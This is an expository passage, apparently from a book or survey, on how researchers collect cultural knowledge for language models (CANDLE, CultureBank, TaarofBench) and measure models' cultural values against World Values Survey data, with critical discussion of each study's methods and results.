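An earlier system, CANDLE, stores customs as ordinary sentences. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, define an entry as a triple:

(subject, facet, sentence)

The subject is one of 386 places, religions and occupations, and the facet is an area of life such as food or rituals. One entry, a sentence about henna in bridal make-up, has South Asia as its subject and traditions as its facet.

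To collect statements about food in different countries, the program started with 8 billion sentences from English web pages. It kept the 300 million that mentioned a country, then the 13 million that made a general claim instead of describing a personal experience such as a holiday, then the 769,000 that were about food. It then grouped sentences with similar meanings and removed weak groups, which left fewer than 9,000 groups. The whole collection has 1.1 million sentences in 60,000 groups.

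CANDLE ranks a statement higher if few other subjects have a similar one, which keeps out platitudes. When Nguyen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for sentences about clothing in China, it produced generalities, such as that people there wear coats, whereas CANDLE had found that the Chinese wear white at funerals. But statements chosen for being distinctive are a poor guide to how people live. For example, another of CANDLE's top entries on Chinese clothing is that only the emperor could wear yellow in ancient China.

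### How a comment becomes a record

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, object that collections like CANDLE present customs as flat assertions, although members of a group differ. They also find free text hard to search and filter. They therefore designed a record with separate fields, and filled it from 720,000 English comments on TikTok posts with the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock". The process has five steps:

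1. A small classifier discards comments that have nothing to do with culture, such as "cool post". It was right about 79% of test comments, and kept some 400,000.
2. A language model, Llama-2-70B, reads each remaining comment and fills in the fields. People who checked a sample found 82% of its entries correct.
3. A clustering program groups similar records and drops any group with fewer than five comments, which leaves about 13,000 groups.
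4. A second language model, Mixtral, summarizes each group as one record. Its instructions tell it to keep only the dominant opinion when comments conflict.
5. A program calculates the level of agreement, and filters and human reviewers remove toxic or biased entries.

The result was 11,754 records about 730 cultural groups. A similar process produced 11,236 more from Reddit.

In one of the TikTok comments, a traveller in Japan leaves a tip and the owner gives it back. The model turned it into this record:

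| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cultural group | Japan |
| Context | in Japan |
| Goal | express gratitude |
| Actor | customers |
| Recipient | service staff |
| Actor's behaviour | attempt to tip |
| Topic | social norms and etiquette |
| Agreement | 0 |

Other fields hold the recipient's behaviour, the relation between the two people, and anything that doesn't fit in another field. A program can use the fields to find, for example, every record about etiquette in Japan. However, the entries are free-form phrases, and a cultural group can be as loose as "people from cold weather". A program can sort such records but, unlike Cyc, has no rules for drawing conclusions from them.

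The tipping record also lists a visitor's behaviour under Japanese culture. Shi and colleagues later had a language model turn the records into short paragraphs for training. The paragraph on tipping begins by calling it customary for customers in Japan to try to tip, then adds that Japanese culture considers this rude or unnecessary. The first claim misdescribes Japanese custom, though a human reader can guess how the error arose.

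Four researchers checked a sample of 200 TikTok records and judged 98.5% well formatted, 93.3% traceable and 84.5% meaningful rather than generic. Shi and colleagues call a record traceable if an internet search turns up enough related information. They chose this standard because the people checking a record might not belong to the group it describes. Traceability therefore shows that a custom has been discussed online, which is weaker evidence than confirmation from members of the group.

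### What the agreement field measures

For each comment, the model enters 1 if the commenter treats the behaviour as normal and 0 if the commenter treats it as taboo. With *n* comments in a group, the record's agreement is the average, rounded to one decimal place:

agreement = (1/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ

An optional step rewrites negative statements, so that "Japanese do not give tips" with a 1 becomes "Japanese give tips" with a 0. Comments on both sides of a question can then end up in the same group.

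The Norwegian custom of eating sweets only on Saturdays gets 0.8. Other values are harder to interpret, such as the 0.5 for a record that tipping is not common or expected in Australia. Half the commenters may have disagreed with this, or the program may have mixed up comments about tipping with comments about not tipping.

An early version of the CultureBank paper defined agreement as the percentage of people who agree. The published version defines it as the percentage of commenters in the group who agree, which is more accurate because the commenters weren't sampled to represent a population such as Norwegians. Most groups are also small. In the test set, 924 of the 1,169 records come from 20 comments or fewer. If four out of five commenters agree, the agreement is 0.8, but even if those five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population who agree would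 run from about 38% to 96%.

Unlike cultural consensus theory, CultureBank weights every answer equally, so a tourist's comment counts as much as a resident's. People who comment on the same video may also influence one another. CultureBank does keep some record of dissent that CANDLE would lose, but the summary omits the dissenters' own account of the custom.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people often post under such hashtags because something surprised or shocked them. The database therefore probably overrepresents customs that startle English-speaking outsiders and may miss customs that everyone takes for granted. On Reddit, the forums with the most relevant comments included AskAnAmerican, AskEurope and thenetherlands. An argument in Persian about whether a host insisted enough would not be included in the database.

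Such comments are better evidence about encounters between cultures, which Cyc's contexts handled badly. CultureBank has records about Americans in France, for instance. It also covers groups smaller than a nation, such as Californians, and recent habits, such as paying by facial recognition in Chinese cities. A bias towards surprising customs may even be useful for software that advises travellers.

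### Models before and after training

To test language models, Shi and colleagues had another model turn each record into a question from an imaginary client. For the tipping record, an American planning a first trip to Japan asks how to show appreciation without offending anyone. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that an answer implied the original record. These are the average scores, out of 100, on records that the researchers had held back from training:

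| Model | Before training | After training on CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | – |

The gains are statistically significant but small. Two researchers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the trained Mixtral to the original 44% of the time and called 38% of the pairs equal. They found it hard to choose, partly because they did not come from the cultures in question. On a separate test with inferences labelled by Americans and Indians, training lowered Mixtral's score from 59.9 to 56.3 on the American labels and from 60.8 to 55.4 on the Indian ones.

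The main test also gives answers credit for matching the record, even when the record is wrong. For example, a model that simply advises the American not to tip contradicts half of the paragraph about Japan.

### Ta'arof as 450 situations

Gohari Sadr and colleagues took one practice and covered it in much more depth. From 15 academic and cultural references they identified 30 types of ta'arof, such as belittling one's own gift or insisting on paying the bill. They then wrote scenarios in a fixed format:

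I = {E, Rᵤ, Rₘ, C, U, A_exp}

One scenario resembles the doorstep conversation between Ali and Reza:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| E, environment | an apartment |
| Rᵤ, the user's role | a woman |
| Rₘ, the model's role | her neighbour |
| C, context | the neighbour has run out of eggs and come to borrow some |
| U, what the user says | "Come in, don't just stand at the door." |
| A_exp, expected response | decline the invitation at first |

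The model under test receives everything except the expected response. The writer of a scenario only has to describe one situation and know what to do in it, and the model has to generalize. Someone writing a rule for Cyc would have to list every condition under which a guest should decline.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and used GPT-4 to produce variants with different surface details. The five native reviewers, who had backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and social science, also checked the variants. Ta'arof is expected in 70% of the scenarios and out of place in the other 30%. Without that 30%, a model could do well by refusing everything.

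GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected response and marked it right or wrong. It agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. Eleven people in each of three groups answered 30 of the scenarios for comparison. (Heritage speakers are people who learned Persian from their families while growing up elsewhere.)

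| | Ta'arof expected | Ta'arof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. They usually accepted an offer politely when they should have declined it. Translating the scenarios that called for ta'arof into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33.1 points. Much of the knowledge was evidently in the weights, but an English prompt that mentioned Iran did not bring it out. Training on Persian text was not enough either, since Dorna, which had that training, scored only 40.7% in English.

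A model could also give a correct reply for a bad reason, which right-or-wrong scoring does not detect. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner and the model should insist on paying. GPT-4o did insist, but its explanation was that the man customarily pays, although it had not been assigned a male role and the norm applies to both sexes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both scored about 13 points higher when the user was a woman.

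### Teaching a model ta'arof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3 8B, using 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good replies, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the appropriate reply in a pair over the inappropriate one.

| | Ta'arof expected | Ta'arof out of place |
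|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Putting twelve examples in the prompt raised the first score to 57.6%, almost as much as supervised fine-tuning did. After DPO, the model nearly matched native speakers where ta'arof was expected. Its score on the other scenarios also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it wasn't just declining every offer. But the percentages imply that there were only 27 such scenarios, so the rise amounts to two more correct replies.

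The researchers kept variants of the same scenario on the same side of the training/test split, so the model never trained on a near-copy of a test question. Different scenarios can still test the same rule, such as declining food at first. The results therefore show that a model can learn the listed types of ta'arof from a few hundred examples, but not how it would handle a type missing from the list. The test also stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a model knows when to give in.

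The expected response is also not always good advice. In one scenario, a boss invites the team out for sushi, and an employee is allergic to seafood. The expected response is to avoid direct requests or hold back dietary needs at first. The fine-tuned model replied that it would make sure to choose a restaurant with something other than seafood, which counted as a failure.

All five models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do much better on TaarofBench. *TARAZ* (2026), a newer test of Persian cultural knowledge, still cites the 2025 scores. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes TaarofBench as part of a shift from testing language and facts to testing how people use language in context, an area it considers less standardized and comparatively underexplored. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects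 that the benchmark covers one very particular type of interaction in one culture. This makes it a poor measure of general cultural knowledge, but a broader test with one or two questions on ta'arof could hardly have shown that models accept too readily but do well where directness is appropriate.

### Is this culture or trivia?

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that systems such as CANDLE and CultureBank can learn only stereotypes. Their argument relies on the linguistic idea of indexicality, the process by which a word or habit comes to signal a social identity. For example, people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", so using the word suggests that someone is a Midwesterner. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes cultural knowledge that can spread among people who have never been there.

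A program that collects comments about cultures finds knowledge of the second kind, since it records how the commenters see Midwesterners and only incidentally how Midwesterners talk. Such beliefs can outlast the facts behind them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Pittsburgh, whose "authentic" residents have a reputation for being unpretentious and fond of sport. That reputation comes from the city's working-class industrial past, but many people there now work in health care or higher education.

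The word "only" depends on a broad definition of "stereotype" that Zhou and colleagues take from the linguist William Labov, who used the term for linguistic forms that people openly discuss. By that definition, a Norwegian's accurate remark about Saturday sweets is a stereotype, and so is much of what Koutlaki's informants told her about ta'arof. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a database built from discussions of culture leaves out whatever people do without discussing it, which is true however "stereotype" is defined. This includes much of the knowledge that is hardest to write down.

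TaarofBench partly escapes the objection, because it tests what a model does in a situation instead of which generalizations it can repeat. But its expected responses are still rules that scholars and guidebooks have put into words. Zhou and colleagues see culture as a process in which people establish and contest meanings as they interact, which no fixed list of expected responses can represent.

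They don't dismiss the datasets as useless, and a defender can reply that a record can be a good test question or a helpful note for a model to look up without amounting to a theory of culture. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3 500 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes about culture. It answered 77.0% correctly on its own and 81.4% when a program added the two most relevant CANDLE statements to each question. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) reports a much larger effect for questions about Latin America, where looking up facts in a knowledge graph reduced a model's errors by 72%. Both tests are more like trivia quizzes than social situations such as having tea with an Iranian host, so they support using records for facts that a model has not memorized.

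It is difficult to know which norms apply to a situation. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small recent model, on 1,885 CultureBank scenarios. On its own, the model included at least one point that matched the record in 81.3% of its answers. When a program first gave it three norms from a separate collection of about 2,000, this fell to between 45% and 50%, depending on the search method. The collection probably had nothing suitable for many of the questions, and the model followed the irrelevant norms anyway. When a larger model trained to write norms for each situation supplied them instead, the score was 81.6% and the answers matched the records more closely.

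*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) describes a system that retrieves entries from CultureBank and three other sources and, as a precaution, can have the language model discard irrelevant ones before it answers. But one of the other sources, SeeGULL, is a collection of stereotypes, and a stereotype about the country in question would easily pass a check for relevance.

Other researchers now extract such records from language models. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), for example, builds a graph of if-then chains about actions, intentions and consequences. Nguyen and colleagues had warned that nobody can trace statements extracted from a model back to a source. With CultureBank, though, one can at least ask which comments a record came from.

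Zhang and colleagues warn that generated norms can make a culture look uniform or turn a common practice into an obligation, and they want users to be able to contest a norm or decline advice based on it. The employee with the seafood allergy would need that option. Instead of cultural competence, Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest goal they call localization, in which developers decide what an application is for and whom it serves, and collect only the knowledge it needs. A recipe app could suggest local substitutes for ingredients. For a health chatbot, patients' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality.

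## Placing language models on a map of survey answers

CultureBank and TaarofBench test what a model knows about customs. Other studies measure which values a model's answers express when nobody tells it whose values to use. Researchers usually give the model a questionnaire written for people and compare its answers with those of national samples.

### From interviews to two axes

Interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people about topics such as religion, family and politics since 1981. They record each answer as a whole number, usually on a scale from 1 to 10. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) reports that the seventh round included 1,499 people in Iran and 3,036 in China. The Integrated Values Surveys combine this survey with the European Values Study, which asks the same questions about values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment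 of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the combined data for 2005 to 2022, which contain 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, and Christian Welzel reduce such answers to two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and largely reflects the role of religion in a society. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality and environmental protection. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), human belief systems differ in many subtle ways but "boil down to" these two dimensions.

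The map uses ten items. Eight are single questions: how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and whether abortion is justifiable. The other two are indexes, one of political priorities and one of the qualities people want children to learn.

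Principal component analysis turns the ten answers into two numbers. It puts all the answers on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains. A rotation then makes the two axes easier to interpret. If zₖ is a person's standardized answer to question *k*, each score has the form

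PC = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

A rescaling matches the scores to the coordinates of the published map:

x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

A country's point is the average of its people's scores in each survey year, averaged again across years.

### What disappears when a country becomes a point

Inglehart and Welzel find that the two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the ten answers among individuals, but over 70% of the variation among national averages. The map therefore describes differences between countries much better than differences between people. Because each country's point is an average, it hides splits within the country, which cultural consensus theory could reveal.

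Two countries can also share a point on the map despite answering differently, since a country's higher trust may offset its fewer signed petitions. Averaging across years hides change too. The World Values Survey's *Cultural map changing over time* (2015) reports that countries move from one round to the next.

Tao and colleagues had to leave out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. All five have Muslim majorities, and the models' answers fit Muslim-majority countries worst.

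Inglehart and Welzel chose the ten questions because the answers distinguish countries well. The questions cover many of the topics people argue about in politics and religion, but they wouldn't help a language model with everyday etiquette, such as whether to accept a cup of tea in Tehran.

### Five GPT models among the countries

Tao and colleagues put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). The prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and for all the models but GPT-3 they averaged the results over ten versions of this sentence. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each of 107 countries and territories:

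d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

All five models were closest on the map to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African and Islamic ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. The models consistently leaned towards self-expression but varied more on the secular axis, with no trend over time.

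Any single point on the map must be far from some countries, so distance from Jordan alone is weak evidence of bias. Stronger evidence is that the models were told to answer as an average human being, and the average human being does not have Finnish values. But answering that prompt means guessing about humanity, so a poor answer may reflect ignorance of other people as much as any values the model has.

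Tao and colleagues then told each model that it was an average human being "born in" and "living in" a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought it closer to 71% of the countries. For GPT-4-turbo the share was 81%. But it moved GPT-4o away from some of the countries its default answers had matched best:

| | GPT-4o's distance by default | With the country in the prompt |
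|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o's answers were closer to those of Finns when the prompt did not mention Finland than when it did. Its default closeness to Finland evidently did not come from knowing what Finns think.

Country prompts don't work reliably for newer models either. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) scored seven models on Hofstede's dimensions, the country scores that the CARESSES team found too coarse. When told to answer as French people, all seven models scored closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5's distance was 159 from France and 75 from the United States. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed different countries similarly, with scores near the middle of nearly all of Hofstede's scales.

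### Small changes in the questionnaire

Positions like these mean little if they depend on the format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They took 180 questions with known answers from 15 countries and changed only the format. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

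They also looked for preferences in a decision task, in which the models rated job application letters. GPT-4o rewrote the letters in pairs, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, so that one letter sounded individualist and the other collectivist, for instance. Casting the model as a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager significantly changed its ratings on three of the six dimensions, and so did asking for reasons before the rating. Neither change had a significant effect on power distance. An employer and a career coach might reasonably want different things from a letter, but no similar reason justifies the effect of reversing the options.

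A model's position on one or two dimensions was also a poor predictor of how it would group countries on all six. But Khan and colleagues found the same for human data, so this is a reason to distrust short questionnaires in general, not a defect specific to models.

In the last test, the researchers told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt optimized by software, the figure was 1.94. So people from a different country were a better guide to a nation's views than a model impersonating that nation. Part of the smaller gap may come from rounding, since a model has to pick a whole number and a national average can fall between two.

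Even the number of answer options can matter. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of 11 countries with a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They conclude that such rankings largely reflect the design of the question. That may understate the model's preferences, because a cautious developer would also train it to answer "no preference". A preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose could still affect decisions that allow no neutral choice.

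### How much of a position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on the instability. For a model *m* and question *q*, their noise-to-signal ratio is

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures how much the model's answer varies when researchers repeat the same prompt, and σ_prompt measures how much it varies when they reword the prompt. σ_culture measures how much the average answer varies between models.

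Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer a question about the importance of God on a scale from 1 to 10, and their averages are 4, 6 and 8. The standard deviation of these averages is 2. For B and C, repeating and rewording the question gives these answers:

| | Same prompt repeated | Prompt reworded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 5, 6, 7 (σ = 1) | 4, 6, 8 (σ = 2) | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 |
| Model C | 8, 8, 8 (σ = 0) | 7, 8, 9 (σ = 1) | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |

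B looks like A with one wording and like C with another, so a researcher who asks B once can't tell whether it differs from the other two. C's answers stay close enough together to place it on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad treat a ratio above 1 as a failure.

The study used Tao and colleagues' ten questions and a map built from the 88 countries with complete data. The 12 models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and small models from the United States, France and China. They also included AceGPT-7B, which Saudi and Chinese developers trained for Arabic. Each model answered under 30 system prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative).

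Of the 117 combinations of model and question with usable answers, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1. The median was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model, failed on none. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its first under 25 of the 29 other prompts.

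Some models also had no position on the map because they refused to answer certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT-7B gave no rating for national pride. Such questions separate cultures especially well, but safety training is also most likely to make a model avoid them. When Nguyen and Ahmad tried a milder question about "the role of God" to get around another refusal, the median ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

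The ratio is a strict test in one respect, since it adds the two kinds of noise as if they always combined in the worst way. It also applies to a single reading, and averaging over many wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, makes a position steadier. More importantly, the denominator is the spread between models, not countries. If all models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high for every one of them, even if that answer were clearly closer to Sweden's than to Jordan's. A ratio above 1 therefore shows that researchers can't tell a model from other models on that question, though they may still be able to tell it from some countries.

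### Answers that don't go together

Libovický tested other choices that researchers make, using four small models, 143 questions from the World Values Survey, and data from six countries. He measured the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a country's averages, with all answers scaled from 0 to 1. Between pairs of countries, the same measure ranges from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

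A Mistral model that explained its reasoning before each answer scored 0.022 against American data when the software picked each next word at random from the likely ones, and 0.188 when it always picked the most likely word. The first score places the model about as close to Americans as another Western country would be, while the second places it much further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

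A model whose average answers are close to people's can still misrepresent how their opinions are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, for people and for repeated runs of each model, and measured how far the two tables of correlations differ. Between countries, this distance runs from 0.64 to 0.95. For the Mistral model with the excellent average, it was 1.62, because the model's answers were much more strongly correlated than people's. Such a model might predict the American average on each question fairly well, but it would be a poor stand-in for a group of Americans.

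Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, also objects to using single points and compares a model's whole distribution of answers with each country's. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. A single question can evidently place a model near very different countries than the map does.

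### Does the Western lean survive?

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including the Chinese ones, were in the self-expression half of the map. Their average position was close to where Tao and colleagues had found GPT models.

However, individual models varied widely around the average. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18) and GPT-4o-mini at (6.05, −1.72), about three units apart, which is further than GPT-4o's default answers were from the average country in Tao and colleagues' study. Two small Qwen models scored too high on the secular axis to fit on the chart. One reason for such extreme positions is that a model can give the same extreme answer every time. Several of the models always gave homosexuality the maximum score of 10, while a country's average can reach 10 only if everyone in it gives that score. There is therefore good evidence that the models lean towards self-expression,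 but not that they have the values of a particular country such as the Netherlands.

The cause is less clear. The Qwen models, which were trained heavily on Chinese, show no less of the lean, so English training data alone may not explain it. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared six models in four languages and found that all six leaned towards American values in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese, so the lean may depend partly on the language of the question. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and the Chinese model ErnieBot had distinct cultural perspectives.

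### The morals of stories

Open-ended tasks avoid the problem of answer scales and are closer to what people use models for. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked for the moral of a story. From Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, one reader may conclude that hard work pays off and another that those who have plenty should share it.

They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and translated each summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, which gave 588 human morals. Seven models also wrote morals as if they were native speakers from the same countries. Software then measured how similar in meaning the morals were.

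The morals GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for a story were more similar to individual people's morals than two people's morals were to each other. The models seem to write morals near the centre of what people say. But their morals varied much less from language to language than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

Wu and Piper call this cultural flattening, but their human data allow another interpretation. The average similarity between two people who wrote in different languages was 0.42, and writing in the same language raised it by only 0.011, an effect that just missed statistical significance. Most of the human variation was therefore between individuals. If a model wrote one moral in each of the 14 languages, the variety missing from its morals may have been more individual than cultural.

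In more than 2,100 comparisons, readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own culture to those written by people from other cultures, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to both. Developers who train models on such preferences may well reward the most agreeable moral over the one most specific to a culture.

Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten to 36% of the human morals, compared with 3% of the model-written ones. Gemini left fewer morals without a value, but it also did so more often for the human ones. In their morals, the models overused values that people mention often, such as security and benevolence, and underused rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. In Schwartz's research, cultures differ most in how much they endorse the less popular values, so these are the most important ones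 for a model to include.

### Why Japan?

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) let language models choose which culture to write about. In a typical prompt, they asked what values shape family life "in region/place" and told the model to pick the place. They gave eight models 1,320 such questions in each of 24 languages. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2.

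The models mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. These countries made up 43% to 78% of each model's references. By language, the share ranged from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Among other countries, five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned both equally. In English alone, the eight models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers. But the United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan ranked third or fourth on politics and history.

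The researchers also compared versions of the same models from different stages of training, in English only. Models that had only learned to predict text spread their choices fairly evenly. The concentration on Japan and the United States appeared after fine-tuning on example answers. Fine-tuned models named more countries in total but chose the same few more often.

Other defaults depend on the task. In *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues asked 32 models questions in 12 languages about laws, dates and measurements without naming a country, and found a general bias towards answers that hold in the United States. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), models asked to write about a successful country chose an Asian one 57% to 100% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

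A model may often write about Japan because it has learned that Japan makes a good example when someone asks about culture, so this doesn't show that the model has Japanese values. Still, a user who asks about family life and gets an answer about Japan sees a particular picture of family life, which the model's position near Finland on the survey map could not have predicted.

### From survey answers to conduct

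People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their real behaviour. Tao and colleagues warn that this may not hold for language models, which may arrive at their answers differently. A person who says that God is very important probably prays and has friends who do. A model that gives the same answer does not pray or have such friends, and a friendlier system prompt may change its answer.

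A survey position is most informative about tasks that resemble the survey. If a model leans towards self-expression when it answers questions about abortion or authority, it may well do the same when it drafts an opinion piece on them. Its survey position is much weaker evidence about how it gives advice or makes decisions, where the details of the request can matter more. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, for example, models judged a friend's depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the case was written in English instead of Chinese. The map cannot show this difference because it has only one point for each model and no axis for such judgements. A developer of a counselling service for bilingual users would have to test the same cases in both languages.

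## Training language models to answer like a population

Developers can try to change a model's survey answers by describing a person in the prompt and having the model answer as that person, fine-tuning the model on a population's survey answers, or adjusting the numbers inside the model while it produces a reply. Each method can bring a model's answers closer to a country's, but closeness can be defined in several ways, and some definitions leave out many people.

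### Averages, distributions and individuals

Suppose interviewers ask 100 people how far they agree, from 1 to 5, that grown children should live with their parents until they marry. 75 people answer 5 and 25 answer 1, so the average is 4. A model matches the average if its answers average 4. To match the distribution, it has to answer 5 three-quarters of the time and 1 the rest of the time.

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance. On a scale with *m* steps, let F(k) be the share of people who answer *k* or lower and G(k) the same share for the model. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance is

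W = (1/(m − 1)) · Σₖ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to m − 1

This equals the share of answers that would have to move, multiplied by how far they would have to move.

| | Answers | Average | Distance from the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% say 1, 75% say 5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Model A | always 4 | 4.0 | 0.375 |
| Model B | always 5 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 20% say 1, 80% say 5 | 4.2 | 0.05 |

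Model A has exactly the right average, but it always gives an answer that nobody gave and leaves out the quarter who disagree. This problem shows up in the distance. But a fairly low distance doesn't guarantee that a model represents the minority, since Model B also leaves them out and scores better than A.

Some studies instead compare the model's answer with that of one real person who fits the description in the prompt. If the description doesn't reveal which side the person is on, the model does best by always giving the majority answer, which is right for 75 people in 100. A model that answered 1 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise would match the distribution perfectly but agree with the individual only 62.5% of the time. Descriptions often reveal little. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites research in which details such as age, sex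 and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks.

### Playing a person or predicting one

Telling GPT-4o which country it came from brought its answers closer to those of people there for most countries, but moved them further away for some, such as Finland. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of such prompts matters. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, covering 13 countries and seven languages. One prompt was simply in the local language, one mentioned that the user came from the country, one told the model to answer as a person from there, and one asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the survey responses than the plain English question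 did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Local language | User's country | Play a person | Predict a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it reduced GPT-5.4's distance only from 0.343 to 0.270. The improvement was mostly in religion, gender roles and work, and much less in trust in institutions and views on democracy. Gemini's score leaves out the 21% of questions it didn't answer under the prediction prompt.

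The distances make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Judging by the number of responses, each model answered each question once per country and prompt, and a single answer can't match a population that disagrees. In the example about grown children, the best single answer still leaves a distance of 0.25.

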